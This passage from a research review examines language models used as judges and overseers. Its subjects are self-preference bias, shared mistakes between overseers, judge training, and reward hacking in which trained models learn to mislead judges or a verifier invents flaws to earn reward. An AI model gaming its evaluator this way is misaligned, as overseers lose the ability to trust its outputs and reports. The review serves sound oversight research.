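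A further test would delete the hint from the prompt and every mention of it from the thinking, then let the judge continue. If the judge returned to its original verdict, its written arguments were not enough to support the new one without the hint. If it kept the new verdict, the arguments could persuade without the hint, and someone reading only the edited thinking could not tell that a hint had prompted them. Running these tests on V3 and R1, and on a Qwen3 model with thinking on and off, would show whether reasoning makes judges better at resisting a hint or only better at justifying a verdict that follows it.

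## Favouring one's own reasoning

Developers often use the same model, or a close relative of it, both to write solutions and to check them. If the overseer then passes a wrong solution, its connection with the author could be to blame in several ways. In the apple problem, where the right answer is $102, they would look like this:

- *Self-preference:* the judge chooses its own $107 over another model's answer because something about it marks it as the judge's own. This is harmful when its own answer is the worse one.
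- *Blindness to its own errors:* the model got the subtraction wrong when it solved the problem, and gets it wrong again when it checks. It would pass anyone's solution with that slip in it.
- *Familiar style:* the judge favours any solution that reads the way it would have written it. Models from the same family often write alike.
- *Shared mistakes:* another model makes the same subtraction error as the judge, so the judge doesn't notice.

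A judge may pick its own wrong answer over a right one because it favours its own work, because it fails to see the error, or because it prefers a familiar style. These causes call for different remedies. Rewriting the solutions in a neutral style could reduce a preference for familiar wording, but it wouldn't remove a subtraction error. A different overseer might catch the error, unless it makes the same mistake. Counting how often a judge picks its own wrong answer doesn't separate the causes, because all three can raise that number.

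### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

A strong model should prefer its own answers much of the time, because they are usually better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated this justified preference from bias by using questions with checkable answers. Eleven ordinary models answered maths problems from MATH500, factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU and programming tasks from MBPP+. Each model then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, judging every pair in both orders, with ties allowed.

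The two measures of self-preference use only questions on which exactly one of the two answers is right. The *legitimate self-preference ratio* is the share of the judge's votes for itself that are correct. The *harmful self-preference propensity* (HSPP) is how often the judge votes for itself when it is wrong and the other model is right:

$$\text{HSPP}_J = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{G \in S}\frac{|\{x \in D_G : J \text{ chooses its own answer}\}|}{|D_G|}$$

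Here $S$ is the set of seven opponents, and $D_G$ is the set of questions that opponent $G$ got right and judge $J$ got wrong.

A judge can have both a high legitimate ratio and a high harmful propensity. Suppose it compares its own answer with another model's in 100 pairs where only one answer is right. If its own answer is right in 95 of them and it votes for itself every time, its legitimate ratio is 95% and its harmful propensity is 100%. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges in the study, came fairly close to this on MATH500. About 97% of its votes for itself were correct, but it also chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong and the other was right.

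The 86% is based on very few problems. It weights Qwen2.5-72B's scores against seven opponents equally: 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Weak models rarely solve a problem that Qwen gets wrong, and the published percentages imply about four such cases at most against Mistral-7B.

Chen and colleagues also found that models that were better at solving problems were better at judging answers. Across the 11 models, the correlation between the two skills was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. The test builds in part of this link, though, because every pair includes one of the judge's own answers. A judge that always chose its own answer would look more accurate the more problems it solved. Testing the models on pairs of answers written by other models would give a cleaner estimate.

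### Letting the judge reason first

In those tests, the judges gave a verdict without writing anything first. Chen and colleagues then let five of them reason step by step before the verdict, and compared them with five models of the same sizes trained on R1's outputs. The table gives the harmful propensity, in per cent, for the ordinary model without and with step-by-step reasoning, and for the R1-trained model. The last row gives averages calculated from the published figures.

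| Model | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 → 22.8 → 15.3 | 48.1 → 41.2 → 40.2 | 65.4 → 21.1 → 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3 → 21.2 → 17.6 | 73.4 → 68.5 → 61.9 | 44.1 → 34.8 → 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 → 19.3 → 17.0 | 63.6 → 40.4 → 33.1 | 47.7 → 32.7 → 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5 → 27.0 → 24.0 | 68.4 → 63.3 → 53.1 | 53.6 → 41.5 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0 → 56.2 → 34.6 | 76.0 → 57.1 → 55.9 | 50.2 → 30.1 → 5.4 |
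| **Average** | **50.2 → 29.3 → 21.7** | **65.9 → 54.1 → 48.8** | **52.2 → 32.0 → 11.1** |

The R1-trained judge had the lowest figure in every row. But ordinary step-by-step reasoning accounts for about 70% of the average fall in maths and factual knowledge, and about half of it in code. The fall was smallest on MMLU's factual questions. Ordinary reasoning also used far fewer tokens. On MATH500, the ordinary models wrote 97 to 237 tokens per verdict, and the R1-trained models wrote 796 to 1,473.

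Each judge assesses its own answers, which is another problem for the comparison with the R1-trained models. An ordinary model judges the same mistakes whether or not it reasons first, but an R1-trained model has made different mistakes, which may be easier to spot. This could matter a lot for code. Against the small model Phi-3.5, the R1-trained Qwen-32B has a harmful propensity of 2.3%, which requires at least 43 wrong answers, whereas the ordinary model's figures could come from as few as 16. If the extra wrong answers were programs with obvious faults, rejecting them would lower the percentage without any change in bias.

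A lower harmful propensity also doesn't mean the judge chose the right answer. It may have called a tie, and the researchers counted a tie whenever it picked a different winner after they swapped the order of the answers.

### When the question is just too hard

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise the main objection to the figures above, which is that a judge may pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. Only problems the judge failed to solve count towards harmful self-preference, and these are the ones on which it is most likely to guess.

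Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answers to the right ones 60% of the time. On the same questions, it then compares the right answers with the other model's wrong ones, and prefers the wrong ones 55% of the time. Most of its errors have nothing to do with who wrote the answer, and only 5 points are left that could be self-preference. For a single question $x$, the excess is

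$$\Delta(x) = P(\text{chooses own wrong answer}) - P(\text{chooses other model's wrong answer})$$

with the same right answer as the alternative in both cases.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with a total of 37,448 comparisons. In their introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, and in their conclusion they report that the remaining 10.4% is above the control. In the abstract, however, 89.6% is the share of self-preference covered by the results that remain statistically significant, which would mean almost the opposite. The detailed results fit the introduction, since around half of the experiments lost statistical significance and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

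Weak and strong judges differ greatly, which the average does not show. The table shows how often some of the judges chose their own wrong answer (in per cent), then the excess over the control (in percentage points).

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6 → −5.1 | 18.7 → −12.6 | 28.0 → −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1 → −1.5 | 53.9 → 2.8 | 50.1 → −0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 → −3.8 | 65.4 → 23.3 | 38.7 → 9.0 |
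| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1 → 12.4 | 67.6 → 17.1 | 15.3 → 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 → 20.0 | 62.0 → 19.3 | 25.8 → 10.3 |

The two small models have almost no excess left. Qwen2.5-72B keeps an excess of 10 to 20 points on all three tasks, although its MATH500 figure comes from only 20 wrong answers. So self-preference is a minor part of the problem for weak judges but a substantial part for some strong ones, and people would choose strong judges as overseers.

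#### Same wrong answer, different reasoning

Even the remaining excess may come from repeated mistakes rather than self-preference. A strong judge can often spot another model's mistake but may repeat its own when it checks its own answer. It would then reject the other model's wrong answer and accept its own, and the difference would still look like self-preference after the control.

As a check on their method, Roytburg and colleagues ran a further test on only the cases in which the other model had reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so that the swap changed just the reasoning. Averaged over the three tasks, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight judges showed no preference for their own version or leaned against it.

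For those three large models, then, something in the written solution other than its final answer mattered. It could be the wording or a line of argument the judge would have followed itself. The exact effect sizes are doubtful, because the figures for the standard control in the same table don't match the paper's main results. But this is still some of the best evidence that a judge can favour its own reasoning, and it comes from models without reasoning training.

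#### Step-by-step reasoning under the control

Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether step-by-step reasoning still reduces self-preference once the control is in place. They had five ordinary models reason before the verdict. Averaging their results gives these excesses over the control:

| Task | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 2.1 points | 8.5 points |
| MMLU | 12.8 points | 2.7 points |
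| MBPP+ | 4.8 points | 2.1 points |

With reasoning, self-preference rose in maths and fell on the other two tasks. The researchers say it rose on MMLU. Four of the five models did choose their own wrong answer more often there, but the excess over the control fell for all five. The two conditions also cover different numbers of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, had 29 on MATH500 without reasoning and 148 with it, so the rise in maths may be due more to the questions than to the reasoning.

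Neither this study nor the one by Chen and colleagues applies the control to a judge with reasoning training. The R1-trained judges' low harmful propensity could mean they are less biased towards themselves. It could also mean they are better at catching everyone's errors, in which case their excess over the control might be no smaller than an ordinary model's. Catching more errors would still make them better overseers, even if their bias towards themselves were no smaller.

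### Reasoning models on open-ended questions

Many questions have no single right answer, so researchers need another way to assess the quality of a judge's own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It measured self-preference as the share of comparisons a judge awards to itself minus the share this panel awards to it. Three models built on Qwen2.5-32B answered 500 general requests, and each compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

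| Judge | Wins according to itself | Wins according to the panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8% | 60.2% | 2.6 points |
| R1-trained Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | 4.8 points |
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | 0.6 points |

Both reasoning models gave themselves more wins than the panel did. But QwQ's difference was 3 requests out of 500, and the panel agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample. QwQ also had little room to overrate itself, because the panel gave it 92.4% of the wins. The three differences are between 7% and 9% of the comparisons that the panel awarded to Llama, so reasoning training seems to have changed very little here. The study's standard procedure takes the verdict from the probabilities of the letters A and B, so the reasoning models may not have reasoned before judging.

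*Beyond the Surface* reports that small models prefer themselves much more than large ones do, with a self-preference of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. But guessing can look like self-preference on this measure, as Roytburg and colleagues point out. A judge that guesses awards itself half the wins, however bad its answers are, so if the panel gives it 8%, it appears to have a self-preference of 42 points. When Roytburg and colleagues tested the 0.5-billion-parameter model on requests from the same source, it chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers slightly more often, which is consistent with guessing.

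#### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided the need to know which answer is better by pairing answers that are about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 models to 100 requests, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The measure is

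$$\beta = P(\text{picks own answer in both orders}) - P(\text{picks a given other model's answer in both orders})$$

where the second term comes from pairs that don't include the judge's own answer. Eight of the models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and the remaining three were close to neutral.

The sample includes two pairs of models with and without reasoning training. The reasoning-trained model scored higher in one pair and lower in the other. Qwen3-235B scored +0.124 in its Thinking version and +0.090 in its ordinary version. With a standard error of about 0.022 on each score, that gap could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1 scored −0.097 and DeepSeek-V3 scored +0.024, so R1 seems to be biased against its own answers.

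However, R1's score is hard to interpret. In pairs of other models' answers, R1 picked a given answer in both orders only 10.5% of the time. Since it could pick either answer, its verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped in only about 21% of pairs, compared with about 74% for V3. The prompt asked for a single letter, an unnatural way to use a reasoning model, and R1 may have been reacting mostly to position or failing to give a usable verdict.

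Subtracting the second term can't remove general preferences, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The term averages over every ordered pair of other models, so it only measures how consistent the judge is. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will still get a positive $\beta$. The measure therefore combines self-preference with a preference for the judge's own kind of writing. The researchers reduced it by 31.5% on average in the judges they treated. They had each judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority.

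### Checking one's own traces

Reasoning models seem to be worse at finding errors in their own traces than in other models'. On DeltaBench, He and colleagues tested how well three reasoning models criticised their own traces and those of other models, and all three did worse on their own. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-R1, whose F1 was 36% lower on its own traces.

The critic in this test lists errors in one trace rather than choosing between two traces, so the result fits a failure to notice its own errors better than a preference for its own answers. If R1 makes a wrong assumption while solving a problem, it may well make the same one while checking the solution.

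A simpler explanation is that R1's errors are harder for any critic to find. Calculation errors, which most critics find most easily, make up only 3.1% of R1's errors, compared with 17.9% of QwQ-32B-Preview's. Comparing R1 with other critics on both sets of traces would help separate the explanations. If the other critics also do about 36% worse on R1's traces, R1 is not unusually bad at finding errors in its own reasoning.

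Tu and colleagues, discussed earlier, tested the effect of ownership more directly. They had models judge an answer immediately after generating it, so that each model knew the work was its own. The models accepted answers about as often as when they acted as outside judges who could see the trace, and at quite different rates from when they judged without a trace. Reading a trace seems to matter much more than having written it. However, the comparison uses overall acceptance rates, so it could miss a small preference that affects only wrong answers.

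None of these studies directly tests whether a reasoning model prefers reasoning traces that resemble its own when the answers are equally good. Chen and colleagues and *Beyond the Surface* both removed the reasoning models' thinking, so the judges saw only the final response with its short explanation. This was a sensible way to limit length bias, but an overseer of raw reasoning has to read the thinking too. R1's traces are recognisable by their frequent doubts and changes of approach, and a judge trained on such text might well trust it more. The test by Roytburg and colleagues with identical wrong answers could be extended to long traces, with R1 and V3 as judges.

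### Familiar style and family

A judge can seem to favour its own answers because it prefers familiar wording. To measure the effect of style, *Beyond the Surface* used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the judge's and the other model's answers in the same style while keeping their content. An "attractive" style cut self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base model Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. A humorous style cut it from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some self-preference remained in every case, so content may matter too, although the remainder also includes any guessing by the judge.

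Training two models on the same data has a similar effect. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which were trained on different data, favoured their own answers over each other's by 6.1 and 7.6 points. After the researchers fine-tuned the base versions of both models on a single set of conversations, the figures were 2.1 and 1.1 points. The shared training probably made the models write more alike, which weakened their preference for their own answers. This doesn't guarantee better judging, since models that write alike may also make the same mistakes.

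If style matters, a judge should also favour its relatives. Three benchmarks from 2026 tested this, with different results:

- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with human labels in several languages. For each judge and related model, it measures how much more the judge prefers that model than humans do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. This removes any tendency of judges in general to overrate the model. Most of the related pairs still showed a bias.
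- *CAREBench* (2026) covers responses on child safety. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. The effect was too small to change the comparison between models substantially.
- *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) has three judges look for sycophancy, meaning giving in to a user's view, in models' reasoning. After allowing for how strict each judge was and how sycophantic each model was, the effects of family were small and differed in direction.

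*Talked Out of the Truth* is the most relevant of these to oversight of reasoning, because its judges read reasoning chains as well as answers. But it covers only three combinations of judge and same-family model, and recognising sycophancy is a different task from finding a wrong step. On current evidence, recent judges show family bias on some tasks, but it is usually small.

### Shared mistakes

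Using a judge from another company reduces self-preference, but it doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models agree most of the time anyway. The basic formula corrects for this:

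$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If they match on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ is $0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5$. A value of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on the same questions. The researchers' own version, CAPA, also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it puts on each option.

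They then had nine judges, none with reasoning training, mark answers from 39 models to difficult questions in 14 subjects. The judges had no reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

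All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a model that resembles a good judge is probably good itself. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were lower but still clear, ranging from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for three smaller judges.

Goel and colleagues call this *affinity bias*, after the human tendency to favour people like oneself. But shared errors can produce it without any preference for similar answers. A judge that has learned a false fact will pass answers that rely on it and reject some that don't. Hiding which model wrote the answer, or rewording it, wouldn't prevent this, but a reliable reference answer should help a lot.

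Reasoning training could make a judge more or less likely to share the mistakes of the model it oversees. A judge that works through a problem may notice an error it would otherwise have accepted. But many open reasoning models learned from R1's outputs, and they may have picked up R1's mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, so using more capable overseers may not reduce shared mistakes.

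A second overseer adds less the more its misses overlap with the first's. Suppose two overseers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 4% of errors. If their misses have a $\kappa$ of 0.5, the shared misses are 12% of errors. If they always miss the same errors, the figure is 20% and the second overseer catches nothing new. A somewhat weaker overseer that makes different mistakes can therefore be a better addition than a second copy of the strongest one.

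## Training a model to judge, and training other models on its verdicts

Most of the reasoning models compared so far learned to reason by solving problems, and judged with whatever skill carried over. Developers can also train models directly on judging. The model reads a question and one or more answers, reasons in writing, gives a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict is right. The algorithm can be the one DeepSeek used for R1, applied only to judging tasks.

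Many of these judges then supply the reward for training another model. This is a harder test than a benchmark, because that model learns to write whatever the judge scores highly.

### How JudgeLRM learns to judge

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, started from two Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their training data was 100,000 pairs of answers to general requests, with a score from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 had given each answer. The judge reasons about a pair and then writes its own two scores. A program adds up four rewards:

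- *Format:* +1 if the reasoning and scores are inside the right tags, and as low as −1 if they aren't.
- *Winner:* +2 if the judge's scores favour the same answer as GPT-4's, and −1.5 otherwise.
- *Closeness:* +1 if both scores match GPT-4's exactly, or +0.6 if the winner is right and the scores are off by at most 2 points in total.
- *Confidence:* +0.2 if the winner is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

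Suppose GPT-4 gave the $102 apple solution a 9 and the $107 solution a 3. A judge that scores them 8 and 4 gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.6, while one that scores them 4 and 8 gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. As in R1's training, the update makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

None of the four rewards depends on whether the judge's reasoning is sound. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rewarding only the verdict as the dominant method, even when the data includes an explanation of why one answer is better.

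The main test was PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons that humans had labelled as a win, loss or tie:

| Judge | Agreement with humans | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.96% | 59.81 |
| Same model, supervised fine-tuning | 73.57% | 67.98 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 78.28% | 75.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.67% | 72.48 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise JudgeLRM's higher F1, but R1 agreed with humans slightly more often, and when ties are excluded the two models are within 0.1 points of each other. Matching R1 is still impressive, because JudgeLRM has only about a hundredth as many parameters.

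JudgeLRM also beat supervised fine-tuning on the same data by 7 points of F1. On a separate test labelled by GPT-4, its lead was under 2 points, so fine-tuning may have taught the model GPT-4's scoring habits more than good judgment. In the published example, though, the fine-tuned judge gives its scores before explaining them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of reasoning before the verdict.

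#### Which tasks need reasoning

The researchers had a language model rate how much reasoning each PandaLM comparison requires, to find out where reasoning matters. The gains below are in F1 points.

| Kind of request | Share needing reasoning | Gain from fine-tuning | Further gain with JudgeLRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Everyday life | 24.2% | 3.6 | 4.3 |
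| Search and information | 18.5% | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Office work | 6.7% | 15.2 | 0.0 |

JudgeLRM's advantage over fine-tuning grows steadily with the share of comparisons that need reasoning. But this trend rests on only five categories, and the ratings of whether a comparison needs reasoning are doubtful. One comparison offers x = 2 and x = 0 as solutions to the equation x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. The rating model gave it 3 out of 10, which counts as needing no reasoning, on the grounds that x = 2 is plainly correct. A little more reasoning would have shown that both answers are wrong, because the only real solution is x = 4.

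### Practice at solving or practice at judging

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of training more directly. Its judge, also called J1, and the R1-trained Llama-70B both started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The R1-trained model learned from 800,000 of R1's outputs, while J1 learned from 22,000 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was worse by design, because it either reached a wrong result in maths or answered an altered version of the request. J1 earned its consistency reward only if it chose the better answer with the two answers shown in either order.

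| Judge | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 48.6 | 65.7 | 85.4 |
| R1-trained Llama-70B | 46.0 | 71.1 | 86.9 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 60.0 | 72.9 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9 | 76.5 | 90.6 |

JudgeBench scores are lower here than in the earlier comparisons because a judge has to be right with the two answers shown in both orders. On this benchmark, training on R1's outputs made Llama slightly worse, while training on judging added 11 points. But on PPE Correctness, which consists of answers to questions with checkable results, learning from R1 accounts for three quarters of J1's gain. J1's lead on RewardBench is less informative because the researchers used that benchmark to choose which version of the model to keep.

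The full R1, which had no special training as a judge, still beat J1 on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness. Training a model to judge evidently can't make up for a large difference in ability, at least on questions like these.

A model that already reasons well can still gain from practice at judging. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a reasoning model only to decide whether solutions to maths problems had the right final answer. They left out problems that the solver always got right or always got wrong, since these could teach the verifier to judge how hard a problem is instead of reading the solution. Accuracy on solutions to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, while o1-mini scored 80.9%. A verifier can do well on this test by solving each problem itself and comparing answers. However, human experts found that Heimdall also detected most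 of the faults in a set of proofs, which have no final answer to compare and did not appear in its training.

### Verifiers that write out their checks

Judges can also learn to reason about one step at a time. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) labels each step automatically by having a model finish the solution 16 times starting just before the step and 16 times starting just after it. If the model reaches the right answer in 12 of the attempts that start before the step but only 3 of those that start after it, the step is probably bad. The judge then writes an analysis of each step, gives a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict matches the label.

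Xiong and colleagues also trained versions without some of these ingredients, which separates the two effects that JudgeLRM's comparison mixed together. The average F1 scores on ProcessBench were:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, written analysis first | 36.2 | 60.5 |

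In the larger model, reinforcement learning and written analysis each added about 12 points. In the smaller one, written analysis added only 2 points, probably because the model couldn't reason well enough to benefit. With a different labelling rule, the larger model reached 61.9. That is a strong result for its starting point, but in tests by Sun and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, a newer general-purpose model, scored 75.7 with thinking on.

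Training data can also make a judge lenient. When 56.5% of the training steps were sound instead of 50%, the larger model learned to approve steps too readily, and its score fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

Some verifiers need very little extra training. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, found that reasoning models prompted to check solutions often tried to solve the problem instead, or repeated themselves until they reached the output limit. The researchers fine-tuned these models on 1,000 checks written by QwQ-32B-Preview, using only those whose verdict on every step matched a human label. F1 rose for all four models, and by more than 70 points for the smallest. A thousand examples can't have taught the models much mathematics, so they must mostly have learned to stay on task and finish with a usable verdict. The 14-billion-parameter verifier also beat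 a classifier trained from the same base model on about 90 times as many step labels.

The quality of the written checks matters as well as the final verdict. When Khalifa and colleagues kept checks with the right overall verdict, regardless of the individual steps, they had almost twice as much data but got a much worse verifier. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless rewards only the overall verdict, on the theory that a verifier has to track the steps to get the verdict right.

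DeepSeek had the same problem with proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) rewarded a verifier for giving a proof the same score as human experts. The verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing a flaw to justify it. They trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to rate the verifier's analyses by checking whether the reported flaws exist, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the meta-verifier also produced those ratings, so part of the rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

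### When another model learns to please the judge

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward without doing what the reward is supposed to measure, for instance by padding answers when the judge gives longer ones higher scores.

A fixed test can miss a judge's weaknesses because the people or models who wrote the test's answers weren't trying to get high scores from that judge. A model in training tries huge numbers of variations and repeats whatever scores well, so it can find mistakes in the judge that never come up in the test. A judge that is right 95% of the time may therefore be a poor source of reward if its mistakes are easy to exploit.

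Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, observed this with verifiers that compare a model's final answer with a known one. Fine-tuning a small R1-trained verifier raised the share of right answers it recognised on a difficult fixed test from 49% to 62%. They then used the fine-tuned verifier to help train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After about 450 rounds, the rewards rose sharply, but GPT-4o's assessments of the same answers fell. Training with the original verifier caused no such collapse and produced a better model, even though that verifier had done worse on the fixed test.

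A third verifier, which gives its verdict without written reasoning, also remained reliable throughout training. The researchers suspect that written reasoning gives a model more opportunities to mislead the verifier. But comparing an answer with a known one requires little reasoning, so this result may not apply to judges that have no reference answer.

### Reasoning judges as the reward

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges without reference answers. Their experiment had three stages:

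1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the *reference judge*, scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9.
2. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned to predict those scores from about 164,000 examples. Some gave a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then had reinforcement learning.
3. Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models trained for up to 1,200 steps with the small judges' scores as the reward. The reference judge then scored their answers to 1,000 new requests.

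In the second stage, a reasoning judge that predicted $\hat{s}$ when the reference score was $s$ got the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

so an exact match earned 1 and the largest possible error earned 0. An unusable score earned −1.

All the models learned to get nearly full marks from the small judge that trained them. The reference judge's scores for the same models were very different. The table shows how closely each small judge agreed with the reference judge on a fixed test (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened when other models trained on its scores.

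| Small judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Low, reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.72 | Low, reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Low, reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.34 | High |

Agreement with the reference judge on the fixed test barely predicted which judges would work as a reward. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but models trained on the non-reasoning judge's verdicts ended up with low reference scores. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the hacking, and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model didn't prevent it.

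Reasoning alone didn't prevent hacking. The 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned to reason only through reinforcement learning scored within 1 point of its counterpart on the fixed test, but models trained on its verdicts hacked it too. Judges that wrote an average of 43 or 200 tokens also provided worse rewards than the one that averaged 982.

#### The blind spot

The reference judge's scores for the models trained on reasoning judges' verdicts rose slowly at first, then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of the Llama model's answers and found that it had learned to write answers that mislead judges, and that it did so consistently. The reference judge's instructions already included a warning about manipulative answers, and more specific warnings didn't solve the problem.

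The same outputs misled a judge that wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. A Llama model trained on a reasoning judge's pairwise comparisons scored 86.2% on the hard requests, close to o3's 86.8% and far above the 60.6% for GPT-4.1's own answers. The two Qwen models scored much lower, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

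Reasoning judges worked much better as rewards by the experiment's own measure. But that measure can't distinguish a model that writes better answers from one that exploits a weakness the small judge and the reference judge share. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning gives the small judge richer supervision. That access may also have passed on the reference judge's weaknesses, in which case whatever misleads one judge will tend to mislead the other. The judges without that access had different weaknesses, which the reference judge could detect. GPT-4.1's failure suggests that inherited weaknesses aren't the whole explanation, and Goel and colleagues' work on shared mistakes gives another reason to expect strong models to have weaknesses in common.

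A high score from a second, stronger judge is therefore weak evidence that training has worked. In this case, people had to read the answers to find the problem. Human ratings throughout training would have shown whether the reasoning judges produced any real improvement before most outputs became misleading.

Shao and colleagues used their verifier's scores to train DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs, and kept retraining the verifier on the new proofs, including ones whose flaws it could easily miss. Mathematical experts then marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Training on a judge's verdicts can evidently produce real gains when the judge keeps learning and the task has clear standards. But the results also relied on an extensive search,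 with 64 checks of each candidate proof, so the training accounts for only part of them.
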